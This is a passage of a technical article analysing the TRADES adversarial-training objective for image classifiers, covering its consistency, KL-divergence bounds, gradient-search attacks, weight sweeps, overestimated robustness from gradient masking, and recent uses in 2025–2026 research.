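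A very small λ can fail for a different reason. Suppose 30% of the data lies at −1.5ε and is always negative, 30% lies at 1.5ε and is always positive, and the remaining 40% lies at 0 and is equally likely to be positive or negative. A threshold at 0 leaves only the middle inputs open to attack, so its robust error is 0.4. If an attacker cannot change the predicted label at 0, that label extends into the perturbation balls of both outer points, and one of the two is wrong under attack. Half the middle inputs are also misclassified, so the robust error is at least 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5.

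Let λ = 0.01, again with the hinge loss. A function that lets an attacker change the label at 0 has a clean loss of at least 1 and a penalty of at least 1 there, so T is at least 0.8. Now let f be 0.1 on the ball around the left point and 1 everywhere else. The penalty is zero at all three points, and

T = 0.3 × 1.1 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.73.

Minimising sequences therefore keep a single label around 0, and their robust error is at least 0.5 instead of 0.4. The same happens for every λ below 1/9. The cause is the double counting in the proof of the TRADES bound. Half of the coin-toss inputs are already misclassified, so making them all vulnerable adds only half their probability to the robust error, but the penalty includes their full probability.

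The direct hinge surrogate also succeeds on these three points. An optimal attack moves the left negatives and middle positives to −0.75ε, and the right positives and middle negatives to 0.75ε. The probability of a positive label is then 0.4 at −0.75ε and 0.6 at 0.75ε, so Theorem 11 applies with m = 0.1.

Groups of data that lie far apart contribute separately to T, so for a mixture of these two examples, minimising T with the hinge loss does not reach the adversarial Bayes classifier at either λ = 0.01 or λ = 5. The examples do not rule out that some intermediate λ works for every distribution.

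### The missing theorem

No one appears to have published a general theorem on which losses, values of λ and distributions make the margin objective adversarially consistent. The condition T* = R*_φ covers only cases where R*_rob = R*_nat, and the calculations above each cover a single distribution.

The existing theory does not extend to TRADES in an obvious way. Frank's proofs treat each location of the attacked data separately, but the TRADES penalty can't be separated this way because it depends on two scores, f(X) and f(X′). Frank's 2025 work on rates does not discuss TRADES. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* lists open problems at the end, including more than two classes and classifiers that may decline to answer, but not the TRADES objective.

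A possible shortcut is to find a loss for which the TRADES and adversarial training objectives agree. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) studies an objective with a nonlocal total-variation penalty, related to the perimeter of Bungert and colleagues. It says this objective is very similar to TRADES and that both coincide with adversarial training for the absolute loss.

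For TRADES, the identity needs a penalty that counts only changes towards the wrong label. Suppose the label is 1, f(X) = 0.5 and f ranges from 0.5 to 1 within the ball. The worst absolute loss is 0.5, but the clean loss plus the largest change in either direction is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The TRADES penalty ignores the label, so it gives a different objective.

### A result for regression

Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, prove the closest available result, for numerical predictions instead of classes. Let Y = r(X) + ξ, where r is the true regression function and the noise ξ has mean zero at every input. They measure a prediction function f by its adversarial risk,

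A(f) = E max_{X′} (f(X′) − r(X))²,

and compare this with a TRADES-type objective that has equal weights on its two terms:

S(f) = E[(f(X) − Y)² + max_{X′} (f(X′) − f(X))²].

Their result is

(S(f) − E ξ²)/5 ≤ A(f) ≤ 2(S(f) − E ξ²).

The derivation of both constants uses the inequality (u + v)² ≤ 2u² + 2v². Since the noise has mean zero, S(f) − E ξ² = D + V, where D = E(f(X) − r(X))² is the clean error and V is the second term of S(f). Writing f(X′) − r(X) as the sum of f(X′) − f(X) and f(X) − r(X) gives A(f) ≤ 2D + 2V. In the other direction, D ≤ A(f) because the attacker may leave X unchanged. Writing f(X′) − f(X) as the difference between f(X′) − r(X) and f(X) − r(X) gives V ≤ 2A(f) + 2D ≤ 4A(f), so D + V ≤ 5A(f).

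A minimiser of S therefore has at most ten times the lowest possible adversarial risk. This is enough for Peng and Yang, who want to find how fast the risk can fall as the sample grows, because a constant factor does not affect the rate. The bound guarantees consistency only when the lowest adversarial risk is zero.

Otherwise the two minimisers can differ. Suppose two equally likely inputs lie within ε of each other, r is −1 at one and 1 at the other, and f predicts −u and u respectively. Then S(f) − E ξ² = (1 − u)² + 4u², which is lowest at u = 0.2, while the adversarial risk is (1 + u)², which is lowest at u = 0. Minimising the TRADES-type objective therefore gives an adversarial risk of 1.44, although a risk of 1 is possible.

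The regression result also has no direct counterpart for classification. It uses the squared difference between two predictions (adversarial logit pairing uses an unsquared distance), whereas the margin form applies φ to a product of scores. A slight change in a prediction changes the squared error only slightly, but it can raise the classification error from 0 to 1 if the score crosses zero.

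## The KL form used in practice

Most networks trained with TRADES distinguish more than two classes, and the 2019 theorem does not cover them directly. Five changes lead from the margin form to the code:

- many classes replace two;
- cross-entropy replaces φ;
- λ moves outside the loss;
- the KL divergence replaces cross-entropy;
- a short gradient search replaces the exact maximum.

A bound like the theorem's holds only until the KL divergence is introduced. Logarithms below are natural, so losses are in nats, except where marked as bits (base 2).

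### Many classes

Robust error splits into natural and boundary error for any number of classes, because the split depends only on whether the predicted labels are correct and whether an attacker can change them. The boundary error is still at most the probability that an attacker can change the predicted label.

The two surrogate terms need replacing in the multi-class case because the products f(X)Y and f(X)f(X′) only make sense when the network outputs a single score. Zhang and colleagues replace them with a multi-class calibrated loss, one whose minimisers also minimise the 0-1 risk, and they choose cross-entropy. They call this extension a heuristic and do not state a multi-class theorem.

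A substitute for ψ⁻¹ is easy to derive. Let q_k(x) be the true probability of class k at x, R_CE(f) the cross-entropy risk and R*_CE its lowest value. The excess risk at x is KL(q(x) ‖ p(x)). If the network predicts class i where class j is likelier, then p_j ≤ p_i, and so

q_j − q_i ≤ (q_j − p_j) + (p_i − q_i) ≤ Σ_k |q_k − p_k|.

Pinsker's inequality says that this last sum is at most √(2KL(q ‖ p)). Averaging over inputs with Jensen's inequality gives

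R_nat(f) − R*_nat ≤ √(2(R_CE(f) − R*_CE)).

An excess cross-entropy of 0.02 nats limits the excess natural error to 0.2, about the same bound as the logistic ψ-transform gives for two classes.

### Cross-entropy between two predictions

The boundary penalty now compares two lists of probabilities. With cross-entropy it is the average of

max_{X′ ∈ B(X, ε)} −Σ_k p_k(X) log₂ p_k(X′).

This penalty is at least 1 bit wherever an attacker can change the predicted label. Suppose the network predicts class i at X and class j at X′. The penalty is the average of −log₂ p_k(X′) over all classes k, weighted by p_k(X). Every class other than j has probability at most 1/2 at X′, so its term is at least 1. The term for j can be smaller, but p_i(X′)p_j(X′) is at most 1/4, so the terms for i and j average at least 1. The term for i is at least as large as the term for j and has at least as much weight, so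 the weighted average over all classes is also at least 1.

The theorem thus has a multi-class counterpart. The robust error exceeds R*_nat by at most √(2(R_CE(f) − R*_CE)) plus the cross-entropy penalty in bits.

This penalty also increases with the network's uncertainty. If a two-class network gives its predicted class a probability of 0.75 throughout the ball, no attack changes its output, but the penalty is still 0.81 bits.

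### The weight outside the loss

In the margin form, λ cannot change the sign of the product inside φ, so the penalty bounds the flip probability for every λ. The multi-class form instead multiplies the whole penalty by w = 1/λ, so a flip adds at least w bits (w ln 2 ≈ 0.69w nats) to the weighted penalty.

When KL divergence is measured in nats, the weighted penalty bounds the flip probability if the weight w is at least 1.44. Zhang and colleagues use weights of 1 and 6 in their main experiments, and only 6 is large enough. This matters little, because dividing the weighted penalty by w ln 2 gives a valid bound for any positive weight.

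### From cross-entropy to KL divergence

The implementation uses the KL divergence for the second term, as *THAT* points out. The cross-entropy between two predictions is the KL divergence plus the entropy of the clean prediction. An attacker cannot change the clean prediction, so the cross-entropy and KL versions lead to the same attack. But the KL version leaves out the entropy, which training can change and on which the guarantee depends.

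Three cases with two classes show the difference.

| Probability of the first class, clean → attacked | Does the label change? | Cross-entropy, bits | KL divergence, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 → 0.49 | yes | 1.001 | 0.0008 |
| 0.75 → 0.49 | yes | 1.015 | 0.141 |
| 0.99 → 0.80 | no | 0.342 | 0.181 |

In the first row, almost all the cross-entropy is the entropy of the clean prediction. The KL divergence is only about 0.0008 nats, although the label changes. The harmless change in the last row has a KL divergence about 226 times as large. A flip from just above 1/2 to just below it can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence, so no constant multiple of the KL penalty bounds the flip probability. The second line of the theorem fails at this step.

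When the probabilities p and p′ are both close to 1/2, the KL divergence between them is about 2(p − p′)². Because it behaves like a squared distance there, it shares the main weakness of the distance used in adversarial logit pairing. Zhang and colleagues warn on their code page that the loss in the second term should be classification-calibrated, unlike that distance.

The KL divergence meets a version of this requirement. If labels at X followed the network's prediction p(X), KL(p(X) ‖ p(X′)) would be the excess cross-entropy of predicting p(X′), and predicting a less likely label would always raise it. But calibration only makes the penalty for a wrong label positive, while the theorem needs a penalty of at least 1.

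Some papers reverse the two arguments and penalise KL(p(X′) ‖ p(X)), which Zhang and colleagues allow. Examples are *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) and the survey *Adversarial Training* (2024). The change from 0.51 to 0.49 also gives a divergence of 0.0008 nats in that direction, so reversing the arguments does not restore the bound.

### The fair-coin ball under the KL form

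The missing entropy matters on the fair-coin ball. The functions f_n have a score of −1/n at the centre and 1/n elsewhere, and a score s converts to the probability 1/(1 + exp(−s)). The clean cross-entropy on a coin toss is at least ln 2 ≈ 0.693, and the KL penalty is never negative, so the objective cannot fall below ln 2. The functions f_n approach this bound as n grows, because their clean loss tends to ln 2 and their penalty tends to 0.

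| Function | Robust error | Clean loss | KL penalty | Objective, w = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| constant score 1 | 0.5 | 0.813 | 0 | 0.813 |
| f₁₀ | 1 | 0.694 | 0.0050 | 0.724 |
| f₁₀₀₀ | 1 | 0.693 | 0.0000005 | 0.693 |
| lowest possible value | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |

The f_n are therefore a minimising sequence with robust error 1, although a robust error of 1/2 is possible. This holds for every λ, because the weight multiplies a quantity that tends to zero. The KL form is not adversarially consistent on this distribution, but the margin form with the logistic loss is consistent there when λ < 4.

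The exact minimiser is a constant score of zero, which has the optimal robust error. The KL form is also lower at the constant score 1/n than at f_n, but the difference vanishes as n grows.

With the cross-entropy penalty and w > 1, the f_n are no longer a minimising sequence. Their objective tends to (1 + w) ln 2. At w = 6 this limit is 4.85, while a constant score of 3.8 gives 2.55. Every input with a changeable label has a loss of at least (1 + w) ln 2, so all minimising sequences reach a robust error of 1/2. For w ≤ 1, the entropy term is too weak to prevent the failure.

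### A bound for confident predictions

The KL penalty does bound the flip probability where the clean prediction is confident. Suppose the predicted class has probability c ≥ 1/2 at X, and an attack changes the label. The same class then has a probability of at most 1/2 at X′. Merging the other classes into one can only lower the KL divergence, so

KL(p(X) ‖ p(X′)) ≥ κ(c) = ln 2 + c ln c + (1 − c) ln(1 − c).

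κ(c) is the logistic ψ-transform at θ = 2c − 1, in nats. It is the smallest possible KL divergence when the predicted class flips, for any number of classes.

| Clean confidence c | Smallest KL of a flip, nats | Multiplier 1/κ(c) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.0002 | 5,000 |
| 0.60 | 0.020 | 50 |
| 0.75 | 0.131 | 7.6 |
| 0.90 | 0.368 | 2.7 |
| 0.99 | 0.637 | 1.6 |

For any c above 1/2 this gives

R_bdy(f) ≤ E max KL(p(X) ‖ p(X′))/κ(c) + Pr[the highest clean probability is below c].

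If the average penalty is 0.02 nats and 10% of inputs have a confidence below 0.75, the boundary error is at most 0.153 + 0.10 = 0.253. Adding the bound on excess natural error gives a version of the theorem that holds for the KL form. Its one extra term, the fraction of low-confidence inputs, is easy to estimate without labels. A similar bound holds with the KL arguments reversed, because a flip from a confidence of 0.75 then incurs a penalty of at least 0.144 nats.

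The repair also gives a consistency result. Suppose the lowest value of the KL objective equals R*_CE and, for some constant c₀ > 1/2, the most likely class has a true probability of at least c₀ at almost every input. Then the excess cross-entropy and the KL penalty both tend to zero along any minimising sequence. By Pinsker's inequality, the predicted probabilities approach the true ones, so for any c between 1/2 and c₀, the share of inputs with confidence below c also tends to zero. The robust error therefore tends to R*_nat, which must equal R*_rob.

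The two separated clusters, with labels positive with probability 1/4 and 3/4, satisfy this condition for every weight. Predicting those probabilities throughout each perturbation ball minimises the clean loss and makes the KL penalty zero. A cross-entropy penalty would still be positive because these predictions are uncertain. On the fair-coin ball, the lowest value of the KL objective is also R*_CE, but the most likely class has a probability of only 1/2.

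### The whole objective as an upper bound

Although the KL penalty alone does not bound the boundary error, a multiple of the full training loss still bounds the robust error. Let c be the clean probability of the true class. If c ≤ 1/2, the clean loss is at least ln 2. If c > 1/2 and an attack causes a mistake, the clean loss and the weighted KL penalty sum to at least −ln c + wκ(c). Flipping a barely correct prediction may add only a small KL penalty, but the prediction already has a substantial clean loss.

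Minimising this cost over c gives about 0.415 nats for w = 1 and 0.621 for w = 6. Hence, for any number of classes,

R_rob(f) ≤ 2.41 × (KL objective) for w = 1,

R_rob(f) ≤ 1.61 × (KL objective) for w = 6.

At w = 6, an average loss of 0.3 nats guarantees a robust error of at most 0.48. The bound is useful when labels are nearly certain. When they are noisy, the loss includes noise that no network can remove, so on the fair-coin ball the bound is about 1.12 even at the optimum.

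This is a plain upper bound, like the one for the direct adversarial surrogate. It implies consistency when the lowest objective value is zero, for instance when labels are noiseless and the classes lie more than 2ε apart.

A true distance would give a closer relation to standard adversarial training. Pang and colleagues compare a TRADES-type risk with the direct adversarial risk when the same distance D replaces the KL divergence in both. For w ≥ 1, they prove

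direct risk ≤ TRADES risk ≤ (1 + 2w) × direct risk.

Both inequalities follow from the triangle inequality, which the KL divergence does not satisfy. For example, if the true label is certain and its probability falls from 0.51 to 0.49 under attack, the direct loss is 0.713 nats, but the KL form gives only 0.678 at w = 6. Even if a true distance replaced the KL divergence, the factor would be 13 at this weight, so the two risks could have quite different minimisers unless the lowest risk is zero.

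### Ten gradient steps

The bounds above all use the largest penalty in the perturbation ball, but the training code only searches for it. For CIFAR-10, with ε = 0.031, Zhang and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.001 to each pixel. The KL divergence has its minimum at the clean image, where its gradient is zero, so a search that starts exactly there would not move.
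2. Move every pixel by 0.007 in the direction that locally increases the divergence.
3. Return any pixel that has moved more than ε to the edge of its allowed range.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times in all, then update the network using the clean loss and the KL divergence at the final image.

Torchattacks, a library of attack code, implements the same search with ten steps of size 2/255 and ε = 8/255. In both versions, ten steps are enough for a pixel to cross its allowed range.

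The search can only find a penalty at or below the true maximum, so the loss that the code computes is not an upper bound on robust error, even with cross-entropy and a large enough weight. This shortfall comes from imperfect optimisation, and a better search would reduce it.

The KL attack can also miss a label flip because it maximizes any change in the prediction, including a rise in confidence. Suppose there are two classes, the score is linear near a clean image and equals 1 at the image, and the attacker can change it by up to 2 in either direction. If the initial noise lowers the score slightly, the search continues to −1, where the label flips and the KL divergence is 0.462. If the noise raises the score, the search continues to 3, where the label is unchanged and the divergence is 0.273.

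The two outcomes are equally likely, so half the searches in this example miss the flip. An attacker that uses the margin form or the true label would aim for −1 from the start. With many classes, a prediction can change in more ways, so the figure of one half does not apply. The weakness affects only training, because researchers normally test finished networks with attacks that use the true label.

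### The sweep over the weight

Zhang and colleagues tested how the weight affects real networks by training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten values of 1/λ. They measured robust accuracy with a 20-step gradient attack. The table gives the results for six of those values, in per cent. The last column is boundary error, which is robust error minus natural error, or equivalently natural accuracy minus robust accuracy.

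| 1/λ | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy | Measured boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 | 64.78 |
| 0.2 | 89.56 | 37.71 | 51.85 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 | 42.33 |
| 2 | 85.22 | 48.22 | 37.00 |
| 3 | 83.82 | 49.67 | 34.15 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 | 31.08 |

A larger weight roughly halved the measured boundary error, so the KL penalty works as intended, at least against this attack. The trade-off worsened as the weight grew. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 increased robust accuracy by 11.2 points and reduced natural accuracy by 1.8, while raising it from 3 to 5 increased robust accuracy by only 1.0 point and reduced natural accuracy by 2.1. On MNIST, robust accuracy rose from 91.09% to 95.65% over the whole range of weights, and natural accuracy fell by only 0.25 points.

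Zhang and colleagues write that these results verify their theory of the trade-off. The results are consistent with the split into two errors, but they provide little evidence for the theorem, because any penalty that discourages changes in the prediction could produce a similar pattern. The experiment also compares networks trained on a finite sample, so it does not show that the data distribution itself makes this trade-off unavoidable.

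### Results under stronger attacks

For their main CIFAR-10 result, Zhang and colleagues trained a larger network with a weight of 6. They reported a robust accuracy of 56.61% under a 20-step attack and 56.43% under 1,000 steps. They released the network and invited others to attack it, and their code page lists the results.

| Attack on the same network | Robust accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| 20 gradient steps | 56.61 |
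| 1,000 gradient steps | 56.43 |
| AutoAttack | 53.08 |
| EWR-PGD, December 2020 | 52.92 |

Robust error is therefore at least 47.1%, not the 43.4% measured with the 20-step attack. Adding 980 steps to that attack had closed only 0.18 points of this gap, so its weakness was mainly the kind of search rather than the number of steps. RobustBench, a public leaderboard on which Pang and colleagues report their results, uses AutoAttack for its rankings.

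These attacks correct the measured robust accuracy of one network, but they do not contradict the theorem, which bounds the true robust error rather than the error a particular attack finds. Robust accuracy stayed above 50% under every listed attack, so most of the measured robustness was real.

A network can also have a robustness guarantee that does not rely on an attack. The code page reports 62.6% certified robust accuracy for TRADES with random smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. This guarantee comes from the smoothing, not from the TRADES bound, and covers perturbations only a quarter as large, at 2/255.

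### Training runs with overestimated robustness

More seriously, TRADES training can produce networks that appear robust to a ten-step gradient attack but are much weaker against other attacks. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, found this in some runs when they trained networks repeatedly, changing only the random seed. In one pair of CIFAR-100 networks, the one that appeared more robust had the lower accuracy under AutoAttack.

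| Run | Clean, % | Ten gradient steps, % | Square Attack, % | AutoAttack, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63 | 24.41 | 24.26 | 20.27 |
| Unstable | 55.93 | 28.72 | 12.15 | 10.42 |

Square Attack, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, uses no gradients. An attack that follows gradients should normally do better, so its failure to do so here suggests gradient masking. Li and colleagues called a run unstable if the model's accuracy was at least 8 points higher under the gradient attack than under Square Attack. The table shows how many of ten CIFAR-100 runs were unstable by this criterion at a learning rate of 0.1.

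| Weight w | Batches of 128 images | Batches of 256 | Batches of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Smaller learning rates helped at a weight of 3. On CIFAR-10, with batches of 256, one of six runs was unstable at a weight of 1, and no runs were unstable at 3 or 6. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, all three runs at a weight of 3 were unstable. Lowering the learning rate during training did not always help. At a weight of 1, three CIFAR-100 runs with such a schedule averaged 28.8% accuracy under the gradient attack but 4.8% under AutoAttack.

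Li and colleagues traced the onset in one run. The gradients of the KL term spiked while those of the clean loss stayed fairly steady, and in some epochs training accuracy was higher on attacked images than on clean ones. They conclude that the network overfits to its own attack, until gradient searches can hardly change its predictions. It may contribute that the attack does not use the true label, because a search for any change in the prediction can also move an image towards its correct class.

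Li and colleagues based a remedy on their observation that some runs recovered without intervention after a large update. At the end of each epoch, they measure how far the attack is from converging. If it is too far, they add Gaussian noise to the images in the next ten batches. This raised the average AutoAttack accuracy of the unstable runs from 12.9% to 20.0%, about the same as in regular runs. Perturbing the network's weights during training, a common addition to TRADES, did not solve the problem.

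They advise against fully trusting unmodified TRADES as a multi-class baseline. Their results support that advice for small weights and many classes, but much less for the usual weight of 6, where only 2 of 50 CIFAR-100 runs at a constant learning rate were unstable. Some robust accuracies in the 2019 sweep may be too high, especially at its lower weights, because it used batches of 128, a learning rate of 0.1 and only a gradient attack for testing.

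The instability is a failure of the inner search. On a masked network, the code measures a small KL penalty even though a nearby input gives a much larger one, and training no longer reduces the quantity in the repaired bound. By contrast, the KL form fails on the fair-coin ball even with an exact search and unlimited data.

Other findings also concern optimisation. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) found that the clean cross-entropy dominates the TRADES loss in the first epochs, which keeps the loss's gradients relatively stable. *THAT* reports that TRADES failed to converge on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and attributes the failure to the many classes with tiny probabilities dominating the KL divergence. This explanation is doubtful for KL(p(X) ‖ p(X′)), which weights each class by its clean probability. If the unlikely classes have a total clean probability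 of 0.01, halving each of their probabilities at X′ makes their terms add only about 0.007 nats to the divergence.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the KL form as a diagnostic and a baseline. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) study training with a single attack step, which saves time but can cause a sudden loss of robustness. They tracked the TRADES KL divergence as a warning sign of this loss, but it reacted later than the indicator they propose.

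*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) studies classifiers that may decline to answer. It compares its method with the original TRADES and two descendants, TRADES-AWP (which perturbs the network's weights during training) and TRADES-EMFF (from 2025).

AI systems that design training methods also reuse the loss. In *MLS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how well such systems improve machine-learning methods, an agent running the model Qwen 3.6 Plus proposed the loss

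−ln p_Y(X) + (1 − p_Y(X′)) · [−ln p_Y(X′) + 6 KL],

where KL is the divergence between the clean and attacked predictions. It had the best results of five models' proposals on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and the worst on MNIST.

If the network misclassifies X′, then p_Y(X′) is at most 1/2, so the added cross-entropy term guarantees a loss of at least ½ ln 2 ≈ 0.35 nats, however small the KL divergence is. If the attack finds a flip in which the true class's probability falls from 0.51 to 0.49, this term therefore penalizes it, even though the KL penalty is almost zero.
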